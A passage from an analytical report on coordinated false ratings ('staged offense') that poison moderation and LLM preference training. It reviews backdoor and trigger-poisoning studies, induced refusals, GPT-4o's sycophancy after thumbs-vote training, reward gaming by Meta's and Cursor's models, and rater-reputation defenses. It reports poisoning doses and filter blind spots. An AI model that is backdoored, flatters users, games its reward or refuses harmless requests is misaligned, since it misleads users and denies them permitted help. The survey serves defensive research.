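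In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models under the same conditions. They poisoned 3% of a dataset so that a trigger would make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points across models. Larger models were not consistently safer. As the researchers raised the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, mentions grew roughly exponentially. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fitted curve implies that each extra percentage point of poisoned data roughly quadrupled the mentions.

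The effect depended heavily on the trigger. On the same model, "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 97 percentage points, "think" by 57 and "please" by 7. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. "Please" probably also did worse because it appears in many clean comparisons, which dilute the poisoned ones just as ordinary examples of a common word dilute false moderation labels. If so, campaigns against rare words should again work better.

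The effects also spread to triggers the models had never seen. The researchers poisoned comparisons that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. The models then gave less helpful answers for 2026 and 2027 too. A campaign against one word could also affect related words, although consecutive years form an unusually simple pattern.

### Poison at more than one stage

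Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preference comparisons. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when an attacker poisons both stages. They tried to make Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen3 give harmful answers in response to a trigger phrase.

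On the smallest Qwen3 model, the trigger worked every time after an attack on both stages of training. The attack poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, about 22 in a set of 24,500, and then reversed 1% of the comparisons used for DPO. Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples had no effect once clean DPO followed, even at 4% of the refusals. Poisoning only the comparisons worked 93% of the time at 1.5% and every time at 2%.

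PPO was much harder to poison. Reversing 5% of the reward model's comparisons or poisoning the fine-tuning examples had almost no effect alone. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's success with about 4%. Their attack may have succeeded because it reached both stages. According to Fu and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr's procedure also uses the winning answers from the comparisons for supervised fine-tuning. If those answers included the harmful ones, the assistant had already learned to write them before the reward model rewarded them.

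People who cast false votes often can't tamper with the fine-tuning examples, so the weak result for poisoning the reward model alone best matches their situation. But these experiments tested attacks meant to make models give harmful answers that safety training discourages. People running a staged-offense campaign may only want refusals, which a safety-trained assistant can already write.

Sanderson and colleagues also describe a method that false voters can't influence. Group relative policy optimization, as they define it, scores answers with fixed rules that a computer can check. This suits tasks such as mathematics, but a fixed rule can't easily determine whether an answer is offensive.

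### Teaching a model to refuse

The closest experiment to staged offense is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), which trained models to refuse harmless requests about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. The attacker wrote fine-tuning examples that answered these requests with an apology and a refusal. The attacker also included matching requests about other groups with normal answers, so that the models would learn to refuse because of the group, not the question.

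With 1,200 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, four models refused about 88% to 91% of requests about the targets, but only about 2% of unrelated ones. When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 2%, Llama 2 refused 68% of the targeted requests. The researchers used far less poisoned data, 0.2% or about 20 examples, to make the model refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concerned health care policy, and it refused those questions 73% of the time.

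The refusals were also hard to remove. The researchers trained a poisoned Llama 2 model further on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, it still refused 19% to 27% of the targeted requests.

These results make it plausible that a campaign could teach an assistant to refuse requests containing a harmless word, especially if the word is rare or limited to a few contexts. They don't show how many votes this would take. The attacker in the experiment wrote complete examples for the model to imitate, while raters can only choose a refusal when the system offers one. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each for 100 passes through the data, which gave the poisoned examples many chances to affect the model.

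Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is easy to induce because a safety-trained model has already learned how to refuse and only has to extend that behavior to a new topic. If they are right, votes for refusal could be more effective than votes for harmful answers, and the failed attacks on PPO would understate the danger of staged offense. Testing this would require an experiment in which raters can only vote, the target is a harmless word, and the researchers measure refusals before and after training.

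Refusals can also spread without an attack. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learn to react to many features of those requests, including harmless ones, and then refuse harmless requests that share them. The researchers reduced these mistaken refusals by accounting for the harmless cues during safety training. The word "gay" became a similar cue in Jigsaw's toxicity model. In a staged campaign, the disputed word could become one too, as could other words that often appear near it.

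### Why the thresholds differ

The experiments report effective doses from 0.2% to 25%, and one attack that failed at 5%:

| Experiment | What the attacker does | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | Reverses chosen comparisons | 5% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, repeated selection of the best answer | Writes answers and poisons both stages | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
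| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Adds a trigger and reverses comparisons | About 4% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | Adds a trigger and reverses chosen comparisons | 0.5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | Reverses chosen comparisons without a trigger | 25% | Harmful answers in general |
| Fu and colleagues, DPO | Adds a trigger and writes answers | 3% | Mentions up by less than 1 to 82 points |
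| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Adds a trigger and reverses random comparisons | 2% | Harmful answers every time |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | Adds a trigger and reverses random comparisons | 5% | Almost none |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Writes refusals about a broad topic | 2% | 68% refusals |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Writes refusals about a narrow topic | 0.2% | 73% refusals |

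The share of false comparisons an attack needs depends largely on the attacker's goal. Teaching a model an exception for a trigger or a narrow topic takes fewer than changing its behavior everywhere. This explains most of the gap between the 0.5% and 25% figures in the work of Pathmanathan and colleagues, because the attacker chose which comparisons to falsify in both cases.

Attackers who choose which comparisons to reverse also need to reverse far fewer of them, but choosing well takes knowledge that ordinary raters lack. Attackers who write the answers can put the desired pattern into every poisoned example, whereas raters can only work with the pairs they are given. In these experiments, DPO was easier to poison than PPO.

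The studies report percentages of different things. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, which was only about 0.1% of the whole fine-tuning set. The studies also define success differently. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired answers kept increasing and reached 10%, so their 18 successes include some much weaker than a trigger that works every time.

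As with moderation labels, the staged votes' share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of an attack on a single word. If the developer in the earlier example added 900,000 comparisons that didn't contain the word, the 60 staged votes would fall to 0.006% of the data but would still be 37.5% of the comparisons involving the word. The added comparisons would help only to the extent that the model generalized from them to the word.

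### What filters miss

Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the poisoning. In experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, poisoned reward models agreed with honest comparisons about 72% of the time, as often as clean ones did.

A common defense is to remove the examples with the highest loss, which are those that least fit what the model has learned. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% with the highest loss, the share of prompts that received longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that removing the 10% with the highest loss left most of the poisoned comparisons in the data. Removing the examples with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons chosen by their most effective method, but few of those chosen at random or by a different method.

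Induced refusals were even harder to find. Al Mamun and colleagues discarded the half of their training data with the highest loss, but this removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding a random half would. They also tested detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. These identified other poisoning attacks with 98% to 100% accuracy, but the refusal attack with only 5% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the detectors failed because they had no information about which topic the attacker had targeted.

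False votes about a word could be even harder to filter, because some honest raters will have voted the same way. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 honest votes favored refusal. The 60 staged votes would look just like those 20, so a filter that removed votes for refusal would remove honest votes too.

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least a different one from the fine-tuning examples. In their tests, a clean reward model rarely picked poisoned answers unless most of the assistant's answers already contained the target. Using separate sources would protect less against staged offense, because the false votes go straight into the reward model's data.

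Developers can also test the finished assistant. Al Mamun and colleagues measured the damage by comparing refusals of the same request when it mentioned the targeted group and when it mentioned another group. Developers could do the same with a disputed word and a neutral substitute. They could run this test without identifying any false votes, but they would have to know which word to check.

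## Feedback buttons open to the public

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the easiest way for a group pretending to be offended to reach an assistant's training data, because anyone can press them. Companies have seen public reactions change a deployed model's behavior without any attack, and researchers have deliberately produced similar changes in the laboratory. There is no documented case of a real group manipulating a model this way.

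### What a group of users controls

Paid raters usually judge whatever the developer sends them, but members of a group can write their own prompts, so they don't have to wait for the disputed word to come up. They can also decide when to vote and how many accounts to use. However, the model writes every answer, and users often see only one at a time. A thumbs-down then records that someone disliked the answer but not what they would have preferred.

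If a group votes down every answer about a word, all the scores may fall together, in which case training would not favor one answer over another. To teach the assistant to avoid the word, the group needs refusals or evasive answers to score higher than normal ones, and it can reward them only when the assistant writes them.

However, honest votes are so rare that a small group can outnumber them. In the Meta data that Han and colleagues used, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Suppose honest users send 10,000 requests containing a certain word. The assistant refuses 1% of them, and ten of the normal answers receive hearts. A group then sends 6,000 similar requests, gets 60 refusals and leaves a heart on each:

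| | Normal answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 15,840 | 160 |
| Hearts | 10 | 60 |
| Share with a heart | 0.06% | 37.5% |

A reward model that fit these records closely would score refusals far above normal answers. Thumbs-down votes would have had no effect here, because Meta's model already treated every reply without a heart as a negative example.

Real training would be less one-sided because the reward model would also learn from refusals of other requests, and those refusals rarely receive hearts. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes penalized refusals even when refusing was right. A group promoting refusals would therefore work against other users' usual preferences.

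### Changes that ordinary users caused

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says the votes likely made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

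OpenAI describes ordinary users voting for what they liked, so this was not an attack. The account is direct evidence that public votes entered the training of a widely used assistant. It is weaker evidence that those votes caused the harm, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not report how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' approval, which a flattering model tends to win. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and got good results on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

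Han and colleagues at Meta trained two versions of an assistant partly on predicted heart reactions from users, then compared them with a baseline in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. The version that gave the heart score more weight, 0.3, received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the word appeared in every reply.

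Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. That modest difference was enough to roughly quadruple the use of the word. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is good evidence that public votes can make an assistant use particular language more or less often. However, the pattern in the votes came from many users, and the test doesn't show how many votes a group would need to create a similar one.

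### An attack using only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary user's access could change what a model presents as fact. They mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In most tests, they trained the model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them poisoned.

In the privileged condition, the researchers put false answers directly into the training data. In the ordinary-user condition, the simulated attacker could choose only the prompts and the votes. The table shows how often the trained model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted:

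| Attacker's access and goal | Poisoned examples | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, false facts | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, facts about invented things | 200 of 2,000 | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73%, up from 34% | Not reported |
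| Ordinary user, insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Ordinary user, false claims | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |

An attacker with only an ordinary user's access could change which claims the model picked from a list. The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words, which is how people normally use an assistant. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of its open-ended answers.

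Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favor something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, staged offense may resemble the code test more than the false-fact tests, since an assistant already knows how to refuse. The researchers did not test refusals.

The model writes its own answers, but this gave little protection in these tests. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 wrote the text the attacker wanted in 43% of trials, Qwen in 47% and Zephyr in 68%. The attack also left the model's general abilities almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would probably miss it.

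Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They suggest that clean feedback does little to counteract the attack because most of it concerns other subjects. Experiments with preference datasets show the same pattern. However, the study is limited as evidence about staged offense. No honest user had voted on facts about its invented animal, so nothing in the training data contradicted the attacker. With a real word, some honest users would reward normal answers.

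The training method also mattered. The main tests used KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes instead of pairs of answers. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but the effects are far smaller than the 51% to 65% in the table. The models also had no second reward signal for helpfulness or safety. Commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

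### Why Meta gave thumbs a smaller role

For Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up. They decided that these predictions were unsuitable for direct optimization, in which the assistant trains to raise the predicted score. They found four problems:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictions favored long answers over questions.
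- Users often voted at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative votes differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict votes from the type of conversation without judging the quality of the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

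Meta therefore used the predictions only as an additional score for ranking replies. Its models wrote several replies to a prompt, and the best-scoring one could become an example for the next model to imitate. In a small study, the predicted thumbs ratings largely agreed with the main reward model, which learned from paid annotators, so Meta probably lost little by giving the thumbs ratings a smaller role.

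A campaign could still do some damage through the ranking. The best reply became a training example only if its score passed a threshold. If predicted thumbs ratings counted toward that score, many negative votes on conversations about a word could keep good answers about it out of the training data. The assistant would then have fewer examples of how to discuss the word normally.

Meta had another reason for caution, because it had trained the twelfth version of its model too hard against a reward model. A reward model based on conversations with the public rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, one of Meta's two measures of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims to keep reward-model win rates below 65% and treats a large gap between the two reward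 models as a warning. Comparing them might also reveal a campaign that had affected only the public data, although here it revealed a mistake in training.

### How much honest feedback is worth

Developers could avoid the risk by ignoring public feedback if it carried no useful information. Studies of what users write in conversations have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained two small models to favor answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticized. One model improved to varying degrees, while the other hardly changed on short questions and got worse on harder ones.

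Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticized answers, with or without access to the criticism. Training on the rewrites that used the criticism gave better results in three of four comparisons on short questions, but worse results in all four on harder ones. Praise was not always reliable either, since some users praised the model for complying with improper requests.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such studies underestimate feedback. They asked models to revise answers that users had criticized. Seeing the criticism raised the share of revisions that resolved the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision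 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These results show that feedback can help a model correct a particular answer, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the feedback. In the tests on real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's complaint, so if someone falsely complained that a harmless word was offensive, deleting the word would count as a success. The researchers filtered out personal preferences, keeping only the 47.9% of feedback that a model judged relevant to everyone who asked the same question. A staged complaint might pass that filter, because the group would claim that the word offends people in general.

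The written criticism in these studies is also more informative than a button press. If a user writes that a recipe left out the oven temperature, anyone can check that, whereas a thumbs-down leaves the developer to guess what was wrong.

Honest votes can also reward answers that are bad for the people who cast them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, including ones in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Because the ratings cover whole conversations, they don't show which reply a user liked. They also don't show what most users think, since the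 people who choose to rate may differ from other users.

Public feedback seems most useful when it reflects whether something worked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. There is no similar test of whether a word is offensive, since that depends on how people react to it.

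Even with Cursor's signal, the model learned to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply, until the company noticed and changed the reward. A developer could similarly watch for staged offense by tracking how often its assistant refuses requests containing particular words.

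### Using feedback without training on it

Developers can learn from public votes without training directly on them. Votes were a poor reward signal for OpenAI's GPT-4o and probably made it more flattering, but user feedback also helped the company recognize the problem within two days of the release.

An intermediate use of public feedback is to choose conversations for trained raters to examine. Meta already sends its annotators a selection of real conversations, and a developer could add ones that received many thumbs-down votes. A group could still influence which conversations the raters saw, but staged complaints could backfire, as false reports can in moderation, because the raters might compare the answers honestly and favor the normal one.

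Developers can also use the predicted heart score to check a model before release. Across ten model versions, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted score and the change in hearts during live tests. They recommend using the score to catch versions that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If Meta used the score only for this check, a campaign that corrupted it might cause Meta to reject a good version or choose a worse one, but would not train the assistant directly.

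Developers who train on public reactions can make the signal easier to inspect. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behavior separately instead of one positive reaction. If an assistant starts to exploit one of them, the developer can see which one and adjust the training. This might help with staged offense if a group pressed thumbs-down but otherwise behaved like satisfied users. A group that also faked the other behaviors would be harder to notice, and the developer would need ways to discount hostile users.

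When a word is disputed, the safest of these uses is to treat public votes as a reason to investigate. The developer loses little by asking trained raters before changing the model. Ignoring the votes entirely would be a mistake, because people may also use the thumbs-down button to report that an assistant has started refusing harmless requests.

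## Rater reputation, weighting and identity costs

A developer can limit what false raters achieve by choosing who judges which item and by giving more weight to raters with good records. These defenses work well against careless raters and people who lie about everything, but much less well against a group that lies about only one word. They also depend on accounts being hard to replace, because a rater who can open a new account for free can abandon a bad record.

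### Who judges which post

Suppose 10% of a platform's raters collude, and five raters judge each post. If the platform assigns raters at random, colluders will hold a majority on about 0.9% of posts, so they could expect to control about nine of 1,000 posts containing a certain word. If raters choose which posts to judge, any three colluders can outvote the other two raters on any post they pick, so the group could aim to control all 1,000.

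Random assignment protects less as the group grows:

| Share of raters who collude | Posts they control, five raters each | Posts they control, nine raters each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 16% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 32% | 27% |

Adding raters helps most when the group is small. The table includes only posts on which the colluders have a majority by themselves, but they can also win when honest raters make mistakes. If honest raters wrongly call a harmless post offensive 10% of the time, a panel of five will misjudge 0.9% of harmless posts without any colluders. If 10% of the raters collude to call those posts offensive, the figure rises to 5.1%.

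A platform can send flagged posts to randomly chosen raters, so that the group behind the flags would seldom decide the verdict. It can't randomly choose who flags a post or gives it a thumbs up or down, because users react to whatever they see.

### Estimating who is reliable

Developers often don't know the right labels, so they can't simply count each rater's mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a version of this problem for medical records, where observers may record a patient's answers wrongly and nobody knows the true ones. Applied to moderation, their method has four steps:

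1. Estimate the right label for each post, starting with the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these estimates to find how often the rater calls harmless posts offensive, and the reverse.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Software such as Toloka's *DawidSkene* works with the probability of each label instead of a single best guess. The simpler example below treats the best guess as certain and gives each rater one accuracy figure. A rater's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds of being right, so a rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln(90 ÷ 10), or 2.2, and one who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

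The first panel of five has three careful raters and two who guess. The second has two honest raters and three colluders. Half of the posts the second panel judges contain a harmless word. The colluders label all of those posts offensive and label the rest correctly.

| Panel | Raters | True accuracy | Agreement with first estimate | Weight | Agreement with second estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
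| First | Careful | 90% | 89% | 2.1 | 91% | 2.3 |
| First | Guessing | 50% | 57% | 0.3 | 50% | 0 |
| Second | Honest | 90% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Second | Colluding | 50% | 100% | Maximum | 100% | Maximum |

In the first panel, one round of reweighting stops the two guessers from changing the result and raises the share of correct labels from 92% to 97%.

In the second panel, the colluders always vote together, so they form the majority that produces the first estimate. The honest raters agree with that estimate on 90% of the ordinary posts but only 10% of those with the word, which averages 50%. This is the same rate as guessing, so the method gives their votes no weight, and further rounds don't change the result.

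In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) proved more generally that if colluders outnumber the honest raters on every item and always give the wrong label, both majority voting and the Dawid–Skene approach get every item wrong, even if the honest raters never make a mistake.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar procedure for preference comparisons. It estimates each annotator's reliability and the preferred answer together, then gives more weight in training to the comparisons it estimates to be reliable. The method assumes that every comparison has one truly preferred answer. When two sincere groups disagree about whether a word is offensive, it may treat the smaller group as unreliable. Discarding raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri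 and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Check items

Developers can also test raters on check items, whose correct labels are already known. Colluders can't earn a good record by agreeing with each other if those labels come from outside the group. In the second panel above, a few check items containing the word would be enough to show which raters were wrong.

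Jagabathula and colleagues point out that getting enough known labels can be difficult and expensive. They also mention workers who label the first few items accurately and then answer at random, so a test at the start isn't enough. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested the workers on five conversations first, then hid another conversation with a known answer among the real tasks. They deleted all labels from workers who failed the hidden test.

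A group that lies about only one word will usually pass such tests. If the word appears in one post in 1,000 and each rater gets 50 randomly chosen check items, about 5% of raters will see one that contains it.

A good record can even make the group more powerful. Suppose the colluders label everything else so carefully that their measured accuracy is 99%, while honest raters score 90%. Each colluder then has a weight of 4.6 and each honest rater 2.2, so two colluders outvote three honest raters by 9.2 to 6.6. If 10% of raters collude and the platform assigns posts at random, at least two of the five raters will be colluders on about 8% of posts. Weighting by accuracy would therefore raise the share of posts containing the word on which the group can decide the label from 0.9% to about 8%.

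Once a developer suspects a campaign, it can add check items that contain the word, but it must first decide on the correct label. A written policy can specify the label, but it can't show whether most people would be offended, which is what the raters were supposed to determine.

### Methods designed for hostile raters

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) describe work at Yahoo on finding abusive posts from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They assume that each post is either acceptable or abusive, and that each honest rater is right with some fixed but unknown probability. Because accurate raters tend to agree, the pattern of votes divides the posts into two groups. The division comes from the main eigenvector of UUᵀ, where U is the matrix of votes, with one row per post, one column per rater, and entries of +1 or −1. The eigenvector does not show which group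 is abusive, so the developer must also identify one rater who is right more than half the time.

Without colluders, the share of misjudged posts falls toward zero as the numbers of raters and posts grow. Colluders can add at most

colluders ÷ (honest raters × κ)

where κ is the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)² among the honest raters. For raters who are right 90% of the time, κ is 0.64. If 10% of all raters collude, they can add errors on at most 17% of posts, and if 1% collude, at most 1.6%. These are worst-case limits, but they apply to all the posts taken together. If a word appears in 0.1% of posts, every one of those posts could be wrong without exceeding either limit.

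Ghosh and colleagues therefore also analyze people who rate honestly to gain trust and then attack a single post. They give a guarantee against this attack that holds if enough honest people judge the post. Suppose again that the colluders' measured accuracy is 99% and the honest raters' is 90%. Ignoring errors in estimating those figures, the guarantee applies as long as there are fewer than about 28 colluders for every 100 honest raters. A hundred colluders would have practically no chance against 1,000 honest raters. The guarantee doesn't apply with two colluders and three honest raters, and the colluders win in the earlier example. Disputed words therefore need far more than five judgments.

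*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 for systems that recommend items such as books and films. It limits each account's influence without assuming that most raters are honest. The system predicts how a target user will rate an item, and other people's ratings move that prediction up or down. Once the target rates the item, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. An account gains influence by improving predictions. Its next rating can do no more harm than the good the account has already done, plus a small starting allowance.

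If the operator prepares for *n* fake accounts and sets each allowance at *c* ÷ *n*, together they can do at most *c* of net damage. In moderation, the target could be a trusted reviewer who judges some of the posts later.

The guarantee covers only net damage, so a group could do useful work for months and then use all its accumulated influence on one word. It also covers only the immediate effect of each rating, and Resnick and Sami leave effects on later predictions as an open problem. That gap is serious for training data because a staged label does most of its harm later, through the trained classifier.

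Jagabathula and colleagues try to identify hostile raters using only the labels. They assume most raters are honest, so they penalize those who are often in the minority. In the simpler of their two methods, the raters on each side of a disagreement split one penalty point. If three raters call a post harmless and two call it offensive, the first three get a third of a point each and the other two get half a point each. The method then averages each rater's penalties over all the items they labeled. In the example with three colluders and two honest raters, it would penalize the honest ones more.

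Their second method gives the whole penalty point to one rater on each side, choosing raters to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the honest raters, this limits the damage even from colluders who know everyone's labels and have unlimited computing power. They also prove that no method can do much better using the labels alone, because any number of colluders can imitate the same number of honest raters so well that an observer could only guess which group was which.

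When the honest raters' assignments are random, that minimum damage is roughly proportional to the number of colluding accounts divided by the number of honest raters per item. On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of the final labels by an average of 9.8%. This is good evidence that the method finds bad raters, but the datasets did not come from known campaigns. For subjective questions, Jagabathula and colleagues define the true label as the majority opinion, so the method could also penalize raters who sincerely disagree with the majority.

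Some later methods tolerate larger groups. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* allows almost half of the workers to collude perfectly and still estimates everyone's accuracy. It assumes that each of the other workers makes mistakes independently and is equally likely to be wrong on every task. Real raters probably make more mistakes with unfamiliar words, which are also the easiest targets for staged offense.

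Even a small hostile group can do damage when a system has no protection against it. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) reports large errors in estimated sentiment when 10% of workers were malicious. The paper tests two defenses, and both substantially reduced the errors. One keeps every worker but combines their answers in a way that limits extreme influence, while the other removes workers who seem to have too much effect on the result.

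### Learning from users when half are trolls

Most of these methods need several people to judge the same item. Thumbs votes rarely meet that condition, because an assistant usually writes each answer for one user. Ju and colleagues at Meta instead compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other examples.

SafetyMix is a test built from conversational messages that crowdworkers had labeled safe or unsafe. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers who always gave the right label, and the other half were all the same kind of troll. The researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the rest. Their best method dropped users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed.

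The table shows the error rates on 1,000 correctly labeled messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally:

| What the trolls did | No filtering | Filtering labels only | Filtering users and labels | Perfect removal of trolls' false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
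| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Wrote only subtle unsafe messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record clearly helped when trolls lied often. Trolls who called everything unsafe are the closest match to staged offense, and in the test with those trolls, filtering users as well as labels cut the error rate from 22% to 10%. The filter also removed good data. It caught 97% of the labels it was meant to catch, but those labels made up only 44% of what it removed.

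Ju and colleagues suggest that the method failed in the last row of the table partly because the data contained no correctly labeled messages of the same kind. A campaign against a new word could create a similar problem if its members were almost the only people rating posts with that word. The model would learn the false label from some members and then treat the others as reliable. Members who voted honestly on everything else would also escape the user filter, which depends on repeated misbehavior.

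A year later, the same group applied user filtering to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). About 30% of the participants had hostile conversations with it or sent toxic messages. Filtering out unreliable users improved a reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from paid workers, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%. Workers had also supplied the test answers, which may have favored that model.

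Combining the filtered public votes with the paid labels raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%. But on a separate test of whether messages were safe, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 87.6%. Public votes therefore seem to have been least useful for the kind of judgment that staged offense would target.

A developer can't assume that a complaint of offense is staged just because most other people disagree with it. Users marked 2,272 of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, but paid workers rated 46% of them as good. The figure was 44% in ordinary conversations and 50% in hostile ones. This small difference suggests that most of the mistaken complaints were not trolling, and Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users may have been genuine.

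### The cost of another account

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or group runs while presenting them as independent people. They weaken every defense described so far, because an attacker can use them to increase the share of colluders in a platform's rater pool and can replace any account that gets a bad reputation.

Resnick and Sami proved that this problem has no purely statistical solution. A system can't tell at first whether a new rater is well informed or guessing, so limiting the damage from guessers means also ignoring some of what honest newcomers contribute. In their model, the lost information grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts the system is meant to withstand. If the damage limit is one unit in both cases, preparing for a million accounts instead of 1,000 would roughly double the loss. To withstand an unlimited number, the system would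 have to ignore everyone. A reputation system therefore needs something that makes each additional account take money or effort to create.

| Requirement | What it costs an attacker | What it costs other people |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Months of preparation, or the price of old accounts | Newcomers have no influence at first |
| Payment | The fee for every account | Poor people and those without a bank card may be shut out |
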